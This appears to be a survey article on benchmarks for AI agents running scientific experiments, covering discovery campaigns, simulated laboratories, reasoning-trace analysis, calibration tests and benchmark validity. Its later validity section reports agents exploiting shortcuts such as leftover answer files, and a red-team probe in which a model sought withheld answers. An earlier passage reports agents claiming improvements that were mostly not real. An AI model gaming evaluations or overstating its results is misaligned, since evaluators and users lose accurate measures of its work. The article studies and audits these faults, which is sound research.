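In the oxygen-evolution campaign, the agent has to use the same limited set of measurements for both discovery and learning. It can order oxides of two or three metals, but the learning gate tests its program on oxides of four metals. About 8% of the oxides the agent can order count as good, so 192 random orders would find about 16 of the 55 good ones it needs.

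An agent can find more good oxides efficiently by ordering measurements of the neighbours of every promising one. But the measurements then cluster in a few small regions and provide little data for modelling how the metals behave elsewhere. When Wen and Liu simulated a greedy strategy of this kind, its NDCG was 0.407. A strategy that spread its orders evenly reached 0.497, but found only about a third of the good oxides required. Neither reached the learning threshold of 0.55.

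GPT-5.6 Luna's results look like those of the greedy strategy. In its three attempts, it found 18% to 44% more good oxides than required, but its NDCG was only 49% to 78% of the threshold. Finding good oxides does not always conflict with learning, since GPT-6 Astra found even more of them and passed the learning gate every time.

A calculation on the Suzuki data supports the same point without using an agent. Wen and Liu used the full set of known yields to pick the 192 best reactions, then fitted a standard model to them. The selection contained more than twice the required number of good conditions, but the model failed the learning gate. A sample made up almost entirely of successes probably contains too little information about what makes a reaction fail.

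In the biosensor campaign, by contrast, the hard part is finding enough hits. An agent has 30 measurements and needs 21 hits, so it can miss at most nine times. Claude Opus 5.5 passed the learning gate in all three attempts but found only 16, 19 and 17 hits, so all three attempts failed.

An agent can fail the learning gate without having chosen the wrong experiments. In the propylene campaign, failed attempts picked good alloys about as often as successful ones, and Wen and Liu conclude that the two groups differed mainly in the quality of the final model. The gate therefore tests statistical skill as well as experimental judgement. Fitting one standard model to every agent's data would help separate the two.

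### An agent that plays the laboratory

In all six campaigns, the agent chooses experiments from a list. TwinLab-Bench, which Wan and Zhu released in November 2026, lets the agent describe experiments in its own words. Its 52 tasks come from open laboratory notebooks, instrument files, papers and public datasets, and each starts at a point where the laboratory had to make a decision.

One task puts the agent in charge of preparing bone samples at a radiocarbon laboratory in 2002. In a blind test, some bones have come out older than they should. The agent has to find the cause, correct the procedure and decide what to do about 208 earlier dates. In most of the tasks (37), the agent has to determine which of a laboratory's conclusions hold and how to test them. In ten others it has to find a procedure that reaches a research goal, and in five it has to find the cause of a failure and a procedure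 that works.

A second agent, running on the model DeepSeek-flash, plays the laboratory. It has the complete records and a set of calculators. These are fixed programs that Wan and Zhu wrote for each task, mostly by fitting them to the laboratory's own data. The agent looks up results for recorded conditions and runs a calculator for nearby ones, adding as much noise as the laboratory's instruments had. It reports every result in the instrument's usual format. A request that neither the records nor the literature can support doesn't count against the experiment budget.

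Because the second agent also knows the hidden truth, it is allowed to report only what an experiment would show. If the tested agent asks whether a contaminated filter is to blame, for instance, the second agent replies that this needs a test. Wan and Zhu audited 7,808 replies and found one that revealed a hidden mechanism without the judge noticing.

### What does a score of 45 mean?

Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average score, 45.0 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 40.2. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 31.7 and GPT-6 Astra 30.7. The experts' route through each problem, reconstructed from the records and run in the twin, scored 97.8.

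A language-model judge compares each report with what the laboratory later found. It gives credit for correct conclusions and for evidence that the agent obtained during the run. If the report misses any of a few core items, the task scores zero. An average of 45 across 52 reports therefore reflects a mix of high scores and zeros. For example, two perfect scores and three zeros would give Fable 5.2's average of 40.0 on the five troubleshooting tasks.

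The expert score of 97.8 shows that each task has a solution that the twin supports and the judge accepts, but a typical expert might not score as high, because the expert route was reconstructed with hindsight. The scientists in DiscoveryWorld, who worked without hindsight, completed 66% of their tasks.

A model's score on one of these benchmarks is a poor predictor of its score on the other. GPT-6 Astra led Autonomous Science Bench, where Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed only 11% of its attempts. In TwinLab-Bench, Sonnet 5.5 scored 28.7, almost the same as GPT-6 Astra. Settings may explain some of the difference, since GPT-6 Astra ran with maximum reasoning effort in the first test and high effort in the second. But the tasks also differ, because an agent can largely leave the choice of the next 48 oxides to statistical code, while it has to judge for itself whether a colleague's conclusion holds.

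### How closely does the twin match the laboratory?

A language model that simulates a laboratory could invent plausible numbers. To measure this risk, Wan and Zhu tested DeepSeek-flash in three settings, using requests from the expert routes of 12 tasks. Each request was for conditions that real laboratories had measured.

| What DeepSeek-flash had to work with | Readings that departed from the record | Repeated requests with inconsistent answers |
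|---|---|---|
| The task description | 41% | 31% |
| The description and the raw records | 14% | 8% |
| The full twin, with calculators | 2% | 4% |

The 2% is three of 126 answers, all in one task. All 126 requests had answers in the records, so the test shows that the twin reliably reports known values, but not how well it predicts unknown ones.

To test the calculators' predictions, Wan and Zhu hid some recorded conditions in three tasks and had the calculators rebuilt without them. The median error was 0.74% for hidden readings that lay between known ones and 2.47% for those outside the known range. In a second round, they hid the data for one of four proteins used to coat microscope slides, and the rebuilt calculator predicted the average result for that protein to within 0.6%.

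These errors are small, but the test was fairly easy. In all three tasks, the calculators extend a measurement along a continuous scale, where nearby values are a good guide. Over both rounds, they came within twice the laboratory's measured repeatability on 19 of 29 hidden readings. If repeatability here means one standard deviation, a perfect calculator would do this about 95% of the time, so some of the errors were larger than the laboratory's noise.

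The calculators matter less if agents rarely depend on them. In the evaluation runs, 53% of readings came directly from the records and another 23% from calculators fitted to the same laboratory's data. Of the decisive experiments on the expert routes, 78% used recorded conditions, 15% partly extended them and 7% fell outside them.

Wan and Zhu also tested whether their extrapolations to unmeasured conditions affect the scores. In six tasks, they replaced the extrapolations with equally plausible ones, which changed between 12% and 44% of the calculators' outputs, and reran three models. The verdict changed in two of the 12 comparable pairs of runs, and the median change in score was zero.

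Unchanged results are weaker evidence than they sound, because a run that fails under both versions also counts as unchanged. All three models scored zero on one of the six tasks. In the radiocarbon task, the correct conclusion depends on how much carbon residue a cleaning step leaves, and the twin has to extrapolate that amount. One model changed its recommendation for small samples when the amount changed. The modelling choices probably don't decide the outcome for most tasks, but they might for a few.

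### Explanations that agents don't test

Wan and Zhu examined every run in which Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero on a task that needed experiments. There were 16 such runs:

| Error that caused the failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| Accepted a mechanism without testing it against an alternative | 7 |
| Chose a procedure on weak early evidence | 4 |
| Used up a scarce material before the test that mattered | 1 |
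| Misread the results or misreported them | 4 |

The most common error appears in a task where a sugar assay on oyster tissue reads about 30% low. Claude Opus 5.5 suspected the pipettes, checked them with water and ruled them out. But one step transfers a single microlitre of sample, and at that volume the pipette delivers only about 70% of what it should. Testing that transfer would have shown whether the pipette caused the low reading, but the agent never did so.

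A larger budget would rarely have helped. The model spent at least 90% of its budget in only eight of its 21 failed runs on tasks that had one, and when Wan and Zhu doubled the budget for those eight, two passed. In most of the other runs, the model stopped with budget left, apparently having settled on a wrong explanation.

Poor planning accounted for only some of the marks that Claude Opus 5.5 lost. The model wrote a plan before each run, and it earned 87% of the available marks on decisions that the plan stated in full and 62% on those the plan did not mention. It lost marks on 11 decisions that it had fully planned. In nine of these cases, it carried out the planned experiment but then drew the wrong conclusion or left the result out of its report. In a task on patients' cells, it regrew one cell line twice, saw poor growth both times and still called the line normal.

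Cai and colleagues' tests with instruments suggest a different weak point, analysing the measurements. They tested ten combinations of model and settings, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which newer models have since overtaken. The agents met 70% to 83% of the marking criteria for taking measurements, but only 28% to 46% of those for analysing them. With clean data files and no instruments to run, Claude Opus 4.6 raised its analysis score from 46% to 79%, and GPT-5.3-Codex raised its score from 44% to 81%. Much of the weakness therefore came from having to run the experiment as well, or from flaws in the data the agents had collected. The test changed both at once, so it can't separate their effects.

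The two studies probably disagree because they leave different decisions to the agent. In a typical task from Cai and colleagues, the agent is told to vary the current at several temperatures and extract a particular quantity, and the instruments don't drift, so little can go wrong before the analysis begins. In TwinLab-Bench, the agent has to work out what is worth measuring, and most of Claude Opus 5.5's failures occurred at that step.

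### Could the models have remembered the data?

Nearly all these records are public, and at least one related test suggests that memorised data can raise scores. In *AssayBench*, De Brouwer, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict the results of published CRISPR screens, experiments that switch thousands of genes off or on to see which ones affect a cell. The models ran no experiments. Gemini 3 Pro did better on screens with many citations, which a model is most likely to have read about. On 19 screens published after September 2025, language models' scores fell more than those of a small network trained only on older screens. The language models still scored higher, so memory explains only part of their advantage.

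Evidence from data that no model could have read supports the same conclusion. *Training-Free Active Learning Framework in Materials Science with Large Language Models* (2025) tested a language model that chose candidates one at a time from four recorded datasets. On a public steel dataset, the model found the strongest steel after seeing 18% of the data with one style of prompt and 55% with another, while conventional methods needed 38% to 81% in their worst runs. The fourth dataset, on membranes, was absent from the model's training text, according to the review *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026). With the more descriptive prompt, the model found the best membrane faster than any conventional method. It must have relied on general knowledge of materials, which a human expert would also use.

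Autonomous Science Bench is more exposed to the risk that agents find or remember the answers. Agents could search the web, though filters blocked known sources of the answers. Wen and Liu checked that simple rules, such as counting an enzyme's changes, can't pass the learning gate without measurements. These checks don't show what GPT-6 Astra remembers. A model is unlikely to have memorised the activity of thousands of enzyme variants, but it could well recall which ligands suit a reaction.

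Wan and Zhu tested whether the models could recall the sources' conclusions. Without tools or data, Claude Opus 5.5 recalled none of the conclusions for the 52 tasks, though it worked out the answer to two. Fable 5.2 could name the source of 16 tasks but recalled only one conclusion. Its average score was 49.0 on those 16 tasks and 58.7 on the 15 whose source it could not name, so recognising a source brought no visible benefit. When they could not run experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-flash passed none of the 33 tasks in which the agent had to collect the decisive data.

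The researchers also checked whether agents were relying on memory, adapting the method used in the tests with altered physical laws. In 11 cases, they changed the true cause of the problem to another documented one but left the task description and files unchanged. In one run, the agent never touched the changed part of the laboratory. In eight of the other ten, the agent's conclusion matched the new cause. Memory therefore seems to contribute little to the TwinLab-Bench scores, at least for the models tested.

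### The limits of what somebody measured

A replay can't reward an agent for a new idea, because it only has results for experiments that were already run. If an agent thought of a ligand that outperforms everything in Pfizer's screen and tried to order it, the program would reject the order.

In the biosensor campaign, variants with many changes are more likely to be good because researchers had combined the changes that looked promising. A rule that orders these variants first and ignores every measurement finds enough hits to pass the discovery gate, though it fails the learning gate. Agents may have noticed the same pattern. In successful attempts, about 70% of the first batch were hits, compared with about 9% of the whole list. The agents chose that batch before getting any results from their own experiments, so they must have relied on the list, the starting data or their knowledge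 of proteins.

Twins reduce the limit but don't remove it. In successful TwinLab-Bench runs, 36% of requests had no counterpart on the expert route, and many of these were controls the agents devised themselves. The decisive evidence was much less varied. Agents supported a core item partly with a different kind of experiment from the laboratory's in only 16 of 104 successful runs.

The choice of tasks narrows the range further. Wan and Zhu considered about 375 sources and kept those with a definite answer and enough raw data to support new readings. This excluded problems that the laboratories never solved, because there would be no known answer to mark a report against.

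## Do agents reason scientifically, or only reach the answer?

The most common reason Claude Opus 5.5 failed in TwinLab-Bench was that it accepted an explanation without testing it against an alternative. An agent that does this will sometimes be right by luck, and a test that grades only the conclusion will then give it full credit.

Suppose an agent has to find out whether a solution contains silver or lead. It adds chloride, sees a white solid form and answers "silver". But lead also forms a white solid with chloride, so the answer is a guess. A more careful agent also adds ammonia, which dissolves the solid if the metal is silver but not if it is lead. Both agents give the right answer if the sample contains silver, but the first would also answer "silver" if it contained lead.

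Outcome grading scores an agent's conclusion, and process grading scores the steps that led to it. DiscoveryWorld does some of both, scoring task completion, procedure and knowledge separately. Outcome grading would also identify agents that guess if there were enough varied tests. Process grading is most useful when the tests are few or similar, and in real research, where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

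Agents with similar results can work very differently. Bansal and Balaji (2026), in *OpenDiscoveryTrace*, recorded agents working on 124 scientific tasks and found that three leading models each succeeded in 84% to 89% of runs. But Claude Opus 4.6 made about 30 times as many errors along the way as GPT-5.4. These errors may not count against Claude if it noticed and corrected them.

### Eight domains, three models and two scaffolds

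In an April 2026 paper, Ríos-García and colleagues studied both the conclusions agents reached and how they reached them. They concluded that agents can carry out scientific procedures but don't reason scientifically, and that better scaffolds alone can't fix this.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b in eight domains, each model with two scaffolds. In ReAct, the model writes its thoughts and tool requests as one text. In structured tool calling, it sends its requests through the model provider's separate tool interface.

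In four domains, the agent mainly has to carry out a known procedure. In three others, it has to form and test hypotheses about something hidden. Planning a chemical synthesis falls in between. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4.5's average scores with ReAct.

| Domain | What the agent does | Easiest level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface construction | Builds a computer model of a molecule on a catalyst | 100% | Only one level |
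| Atomic force microscopy | Operates a microscope and analyses its images | 100% | 0% |
| Machine learning | Trains a model to predict the energies of materials | 73% | Only one level |
| Molecular simulation | Simulates melting and other processes | 53% | 70% |
| Synthesis planning | Plans how to make a molecule within a budget | 85% | 38% |
| Circuit inference | Works out a hidden network of resistors | 73% | Only one level |
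| Qualitative analysis | Identifies the ions in a solution by adding reagents | 60% | 28% |
| Structure elucidation | Works out a molecule's structure from its spectra | 42% | 39% |

Scores tend to be lower when the agent has to test hypotheses, but Sonnet 4.5 scored zero on the hardest microscope tasks, which Ríos-García and colleagues classify as procedural. That label is debatable, because at that level the agent gets only a goal and has to derive a mathematical relationship itself.

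### How much does the scaffold matter?

Ríos-García and colleagues also gave each model a written quiz in every domain, with some questions on facts and others on reasoning, and used the answers to estimate its knowledge and reasoning ability. They then fitted a statistical model that predicts success in the experiments from these two estimates, the domain, the difficulty level and the scaffold. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation in success that the statistical model could explain. The domain and level accounted for 30.1%, and the scaffold for only 1.5%.

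These shares depend on how much each factor varied in the study. If a gardener gives some plants ten times as much water as others but keeps them all on the same windowsill, light will explain almost none of the difference in growth, even though plants need it. The three models differed greatly in ability, while the two scaffolds differed mainly in how the model writes its requests. Ríos-García and colleagues acknowledge that they left out more elaborate scaffolds, such as those with planners or several cooperating agents. The 1.5% therefore reflects the difference between two simple scaffolds and is little guide to what a better one could do.

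Even these two scaffolds produced very different results with gpt-oss-120b. It scored 0% with ReAct and 100% with structured tool calling in surface construction, 0% and 80% in machine learning, and 5% and 78% on the easiest synthesis tasks. Formatting errors probably explain much of the gap, since 41% of the model's traces contained malformed responses. The statistical model assumes that a scaffold has the same effect on all three language models, so it can't represent a scaffold that greatly lowers one model's scores and slightly raises another's.

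### Labelling a trace step by step

Ríos-García and colleagues studied the agents' reasoning in 626 traces, each a complete record of one run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each trace in overlapping windows of 20 messages and labelled the steps as hypothesis, test, evidence, judgement, update or commitment. It then drew arrows between related steps, for example from a piece of evidence to the hypothesis it contradicts. Software searched the resulting diagrams for patterns. A piece of evidence with no arrow to a later step counts as ignored, and a hypothesis with no arrow to a test counts as untested.

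In one trace, the agent proposed that an unknown molecule was an isopropyl ester. The simulated spectrum of the ester had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed three. The agent wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then blamed the simulation for the mismatch and submitted the isopropyl ester. In another trace, the agent obtained a list of 20 candidate structures that included the right one, but guessed structures one at a time instead of using the list.

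Agents ignored at least one piece of evidence in 68% of traces and left a claim untested in 53%. They revised a hypothesis in response to a refutation in 26% of traces, and tested one hypothesis in several independent ways in only 7%.

| Share of traces in which the agent... | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored some evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Left a claim untested | 48% | 44% | 72% |
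| Revised a hypothesis after a refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Never revised any hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best results in most domains but also ignored evidence in the most traces. It made more tool calls than the other models, and an agent that collects more evidence has more chances to leave some of it unused. Under the labelling rules, every reply from the environment counts as evidence, apparently even a confirmation that a file has been copied. This may be why agents ignored evidence more often in the procedural domains (82% of traces) than in the hypothesis-driven ones (60%).

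The 26% is also hard to interpret because it is a share of all traces, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent's hypothesis and the agent had no reason to revise it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a hypothesis after a refutation in 41% of its traces and left a contradiction unresolved in 23%. These results show a serious weakness, but they also show that the model can learn from evidence. It revised hypotheses about three times as often as gpt-oss-120b, which suggests that newer models might do better still.

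### Can the labels be trusted?

Three experts checked the labels on 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of them, but they seem to have judged only the labels and arrows that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had produced. Evidence counts as "ignored" when an arrow is missing, and the model had instructions to omit an arrow when in doubt and to support each one with a quotation. The check therefore provides little information about how many arrows the model missed, and the 68% figure for ignored evidence could be too high.

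The paper's appendix also gives conflicting figures for how often agents revise after a refutation. Its text reports 4% of traces for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o, while its table reports 41% and 21%. The table is consistent with the 26% in the main text, so it is probably correct.

A more basic problem is that the labels cover only what the agent wrote. A model may use a result without mentioning it, or write a justification that had no influence on its answer. Because the labels depend on written reasoning, the researchers labelled only ReAct traces, in which the model writes out its thoughts. The labels therefore can't show whether the same faults occur with structured tool calling.

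Human experts marked other behaviour, such as planning and repetition, in 773 traces from both scaffolds. The model mattered more than the scaffold for most kinds of behaviour, but not all. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stated a plan 240 times with ReAct and 34 times with structured tool calling.

Ríos-García and colleagues write that human practitioners adapt their reasoning to the problem, but they didn't analyze reasoning traces from human scientists. They compared the agents with an ideal that people don't always meet either, as the overconfident children in Klahr and Dunbar's experiments show. Without human traces, we can't tell whether 26% is low compared with scientists working on the same tasks.

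### Counting what agents ran as well as what they wrote

*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems. A language model extracts the agent's statements, but a statement gets credit only if the agent ran something that tested it. Most scores measure the share of opportunities that the agent took. The revision score, for example, covers only ideas that evidence contradicted, and measures how often the agent repaired the idea or explained why it had failed.

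Shi and colleagues scored 119 existing runs, some of them on tasks in which an agent further trains a language model. On those tasks, average revision scores ranged from 43% for GPT-5.6 to 67% for GLM-5.2. These figures aren't comparable with the 26% from Ríos-García and colleagues, because the tasks and method differ, but they suggest that newer agents respond properly to about half of the refutations they meet. Only 16% to 29% of the improvements the agents reported were real. Unsupported claims are also a problem in research papers that agents write.

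Hidden reasoning can distort these scores too. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score for basing its beliefs on evidence, at 0.78, but scored only 0.08 for running experiments that answer its questions. Shi and colleagues explain that a model scores low on experiments if the record omits its reasoning, because the program can't identify the question each experiment was meant to answer.

### Starting from someone else's progress

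Ríos-García and colleagues also tested whether agents do better if they start partway through a successful run. They copied the thoughts and actions from an earlier run into the agent's history, repeated the actions in the environment, and let the agent continue. Some agents received only the first one or two steps, and others received everything except the last one or two steps.

In the machine-learning domain, giving agents one or two steps from a successful run was enough to raise their success rate. In structure elucidation, qualitative analysis and synthesis planning, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole run. When agents were given the last steps of failed runs, their success rate fell sharply in structure elucidation and qualitative analysis, to at most 12%. They continued the failed approach instead of questioning it.

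Ríos-García and colleagues treat giving an agent a transcript of the early steps of a successful run as an extreme form of scaffolding, and conclude that the faults persist despite it. But those steps may be mostly routine measurements that the agent would have made anyway, in which case copying them would help little. A transcript also doesn't make an agent check its hypothesis, which a scaffold can do. And the experiment measured whether the agent succeeded, not whether it handled evidence better.

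The pass^k values below 0.05 in structure elucidation and qualitative analysis come from the same experiment. They show that the agents were unreliable on these tasks, but they aren't separate evidence of bad reasoning. Even an agent that succeeds 47% of the time has a chance of just under 0.05 of succeeding in all four attempts (pass^4 = 0.47⁴). The researchers also chose tasks that agents solved in 20% to 80% of attempts, so that they would have both successful and failed runs to copy. This excluded tasks that an agent solves every time, so pass^k had to fall quickly as k increased.

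### Making agents record their beliefs

If agents neglect evidence, a scaffold could require them to deal with it. Takahara and Mizoguchi's Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, released in July 2026, does this (*Toward Auditable AI Scientists*). The agent enters each hypothesis in a registry, with the probability that it is true. It can change this probability only by attaching evidence that it certifies as sound. The software accepts a verdict of "supported" only if the probability is at least 0.8, and "refuted" only if it is 0.2 or below.

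They tested the protocol on three questions about which crystal structures a computer model of atomic forces prefers, and why. In one run, GPT-5.5 gave a plausible electronic explanation a probability of 0.50. The evidence lowered it to 0.14, so the agent rejected the explanation. It then proposed a refined version with a probability of 0.58, which also fell, to 0.18. Anyone can follow these changes in the registry, but doing so in an ordinary log would be difficult.

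For one question, Takahara and Mizoguchi compared three runs with the protocol and three with a planning scaffold. With the planning scaffold, GPT-5.5 spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. With the protocol, a belief update followed 78% of the steps that recorded evidence. This comparison is nearly circular because a step counts as a belief update when the agent uses the protocol's tool for changing a probability, and the planning scaffold has no such tool. Takahara and Mizoguchi also didn't test whether the protocol led to more correct conclusions.

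Recording a belief doesn't ensure that the agent tests it severely. Every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended as supported. The agent may have judged these hypotheses well, or it may have tested the ones it favoured too leniently. Weaker models used the protocol less. GPT-5.5 proposed an average of 14.7 hypotheses per run, while GPT-4.1 proposed 4.0. In one run, GPT-4.1 ran computations but never attached the results to a hypothesis. Takahara and Mizoguchi agree with Ríos-García and colleagues that a scaffold can't replace a capable model.

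EpiCompass, the scaffold that keeps a tree of hypotheses and evidence, provides a better test because the environments check its conclusions against a hidden truth. Yu and colleagues first examined the failures of a plain ReAct agent running on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In about a quarter of them, the agent recognised that the evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. EpiCompass checks each hypothesis against all the data so far and makes the agent review the whole tree before it submits an answer.

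With EpiCompass, agents made fewer unsupported claims and less often failed to revise their beliefs. Their main scores improved on all three benchmarks for all three models, with the same experimental budget. On NewtonBench and a test with enzymes, accuracy was up to about a fifth higher than with the best competing scaffold. EpiCompass uses more computation than ReAct because it generates four candidates for every hypothesis. But one of the competing scaffolds also generates four, so computation alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

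EvoBelief had a larger effect in DiscoveryWorld's Reactor Lab, but its builders had written much of the experimental method into the code. Scaffolds can therefore fix at least part of the problem, especially when their builders already know a good method for the task.

### Does an agent know how sure to be?

Another approach, which doesn't require reading an agent's reasoning, is to ask how sure the agent is and check whether its confidence is justified. An agent is well calibrated if about 95% of the ranges it is 95% sure of contain the truth. Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026), in *SciResearch-Eval*, tested this in November 2026 with a common laboratory problem, measuring how a plate of material conducts, stores and loses heat.

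The agent receives readings from one experiment on a heated plate and can design four more. It fits a simulator to the readings and reports a 95% range for each of three properties. The "real" plate is a more detailed simulation, so the true values are known exactly. In some tasks, the agent's simulator lacks part of the plate's physics, such as a glued joint inside it. In one task with a hidden joint, the best fit looked almost perfect, but its conductivity value was 12% too low.

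The interval score combines the width of a range with a penalty for missing the truth:

$$\mathrm{IS}=(u-l)+40\,\max(l-y,\,0)+40\,\max(y-u,\,0)$$

Here l and u are the ends of the range and y is the true value, all as base-10 logarithms. Lower scores are better, and an agent scores best on average when it reports its actual estimate of the range.

In a practice task, the plate's conductivity rose with temperature, and the true value at room temperature was 0.70. Claude Opus 5.5 heated the plate strongly in every experiment and reported a range of 0.80 to 1.75. On a base-10 log scale, this range is 0.34 wide and misses the true value by 0.058, so it scores 0.34 + 40 × 0.058 = 2.66, where lower is better. GPT-6 Astra added experiments with gentle heating, in which the conductivity hardly changes, and reported 0.68 to 0.72, which scores 0.025. A very vague range of 0.35 to 1.40 would have scored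 0.60, much better than Claude's 2.66, because it includes the true value.

Weston and colleagues ran nine models three times on each of 93 tasks. The models mostly did well when the simulator had the right physics. The table gives results for the 38 tasks in which it did not.

| Model | Ranges that contained the truth | Runs in which the agent named the missing physics | Ranges that contained the truth, with more reasoning |
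|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 89% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 66% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 35% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 25% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 14% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 3% | 45% |

Three open-weight models did worse than Sonnet 4.5, with 20% to 38% of their ranges containing the true value. Fable 5.2 and Astra did not succeed by reporting wider ranges. Astra's ranges were no wider than Opus 5.5's, and its typical error was about 0.2%, compared with 17% for Opus 5.5. Astra ran a gentle experiment in 70% of these tasks and Opus 5.5 in 8%. Astra nearly always based its answer on a single set of readings that the simulator could explain, while Opus 5.5 often combined inconsistent readings.

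Grading agents on whether they could predict a further measurement would have missed much of this, because all the current Claude models and Astra did so within their stated ranges even when their values for the properties were wrong. Grading their explanations would also have been misleading, because 82% of Astra's ranges contained the true value when it failed to name the missing physics, compared with 77% of Opus 5.5's when it did name it.

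### Advice, effort and training

All nine models used the same scaffold, so the large gaps between them support the view of Ríos-García and colleagues that the model matters most. Advice in the prompt also had limited effect. Weston and colleagues told the three Claude 5.5 models to widen their ranges in case the simulator was wrong, but this changed almost nothing. When they then described Astra's strategy, the models followed it and their interval scores improved by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5, but the share of ranges that contained the truth rose by at most seven percentage points.

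But the results count against the broader claim that current agents don't reason scientifically. Without a special scaffold, Fable 5.2 and Astra recognised when their tools were unreliable or designed experiments that avoided the problem. Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model in the April study, did neither. Some of the faults that Ríos-García and colleagues found are therefore probably specific to older models.

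Ríos-García and colleagues also argue that models should be trained to reason better. But the Claude 5.5 models improved without further training when Weston and colleagues let them reason for longer. Opus 5.5 wrote about 47,000 tokens (word fragments) per run instead of 3,500, and its ranges became almost as reliable as Fable 5.2's. It still rarely ran gentle experiments but got much better at choosing which readings to trust. The model already had the ability, and a scaffold might draw it out at a lower cost. Weston and colleagues plan to test one on the same budget.

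## How far can a benchmark score be trusted?

In the heated-plate test, 62% of Claude Opus 5.5's ranges contained the true value at one reasoning setting and 97% at another. Both figures are correct, so a score must depend on more than the ability the builders wanted to measure.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its builders say it measures. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote about the idea in 1955, for qualities that nobody can observe directly. Research ability is such a quality. It shows only in how an agent does on tasks, and an agent can do well or badly on a task for other reasons. (Predictive validity, which is whether scores forecast results outside the test, is a separate question.)

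Benchmark builders can care about construct validity and still get it wrong. *CORE-Bench* (2024) gives an agent the code and data of a published paper, and the agent has to get the code running and answer questions about the results. Its builders designed it with construct validity in mind and predicted that better scores would "directly translate" into more reproducible research. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, including several of the original builders, went through the logs of the best agents, looking in particular for agents that read an answer from a file left over from an earlier run. They found that 20 of the 45 tasks at the hardest level allowed shortcuts. They also found 15 errors, including wrong answer keys and unsolvable tasks.

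Shortcuts raise scores and errors lower them, and neither effect is visible in an average. These problems were hard to spot in 2024 because agents then rarely got far enough to run into them. Nadgir and colleagues removed or repaired the faulty tasks, added ten new ones and tested agents on the corrected version. The best five still scored between 97% and 100%. The high scores were therefore mostly genuine, but confirming this required reading the logs.

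### Can an agent score without doing the research?

A quick way to find a shortcut is to remove something the task should require and see whether the score falls. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which models got top scores on questions about chest X-rays without receiving the X-rays.

To audit Autonomous Science Bench, their six campaigns on published laboratory data, Wen and Liu started with an agent that does nothing, which has to score zero. They then wrote predictors that order no measurements and rank the unseen designs using the free starting data or a rule of thumb. They tried five such predictors in the biosensor campaign, including one that assigned random scores. All five had a median NDCG below 0.03, compared with a pass mark of 0.70.

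The catalogue count, a strategy that ordered measurements but ignored the results, did much better. It orders the biosensors with the most changes first, and it found about 23 good ones in 30 orders. The discovery gate requires 21, and Wen and Liu's reference program, which learns from its results, found 24. The catalogue count failed only the learning gate, with an NDCG of about 0.49. If the benchmark had counted only good finds, the catalogue count would have looked almost as good as the reference program.

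The coercivity campaign had a similar problem, because its source paper points towards cobalt–nickel alloys. Ordering the 64 alloys closest to an even cobalt–nickel mixture, without looking at any results, finds 39 of the top 60. A random choice of 64 from the 604 on offer would find about six. Wen and Liu therefore changed the scoring. The score now uses the ten best alloys from each of the campaign's two regions:

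$$\text{score}=\frac12\cdot\frac{\text{found in the worse-covered region}}{10}+\frac12\cdot\frac{\text{found in both regions together}}{20}$$

An agent that finds all ten in one region and none in the other scores 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. An agent that finds six in each scores 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60, which is the pass mark. A pass mark of 0.50 would have been too low, because the best of 66 fixed rules about composition scored exactly 0.50.

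Wen and Liu also withheld information that would have given answers away. In the nuclease data, the share of active enzymes ranged from 0.5% to 76% across sub-libraries, so an agent that knew the sub-library names could have picked good enzymes without learning anything about enzymes.

An audit like this covers only the rules that someone thought to try, and its results can depend on how the builders divide the data. When Wen and Liu divided the biosensor data in 30 ways, the catalogue count passed both gates in two of them. In the Suzuki campaign, the pass marks work for the starting data that agents receive. But with three other sets of starting data, a method that learned nothing from new measurements did about as well as the reference program.

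A sound method can also fail by chance. The reference program for the oxygen-evolution campaign passed with only 6 of 12 orderings of the catalogue, although the order has no scientific meaning and only breaks ties in the first round. An agent that narrowly fails this campaign may have been unlucky.

Researchers can also have a capable agent search for shortcuts. On four TwinLab-Bench tasks, Wan and Zhu told Claude Opus 5.5 that the laboratory was simulated and that the model was allowed to exploit any weakness. It made nine attempts, all of which failed. Seven were requests for the answer or for other information that the laboratory staff were supposed to withhold. When Wan and Zhu asked it to look for flaws instead, it reported 39, of which 13 were real and none affected the scoring.

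Agents passed none of 33 tasks when Wan and Zhu allowed them no experiments. This result is informative because DeepSeek-flash could solve some of the tasks, passing six with its normal budget.

### Can a language model mark the answers?

Many of these benchmarks use a language-model judge to mark written conclusions. A judge can make mistakes and can favour answers that resemble its own. In DiscoverPhysics, Claude Opus 4.6 marked the explanations, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.7, received the highest average mark, 0.61 to GPT-5.5's 0.59.

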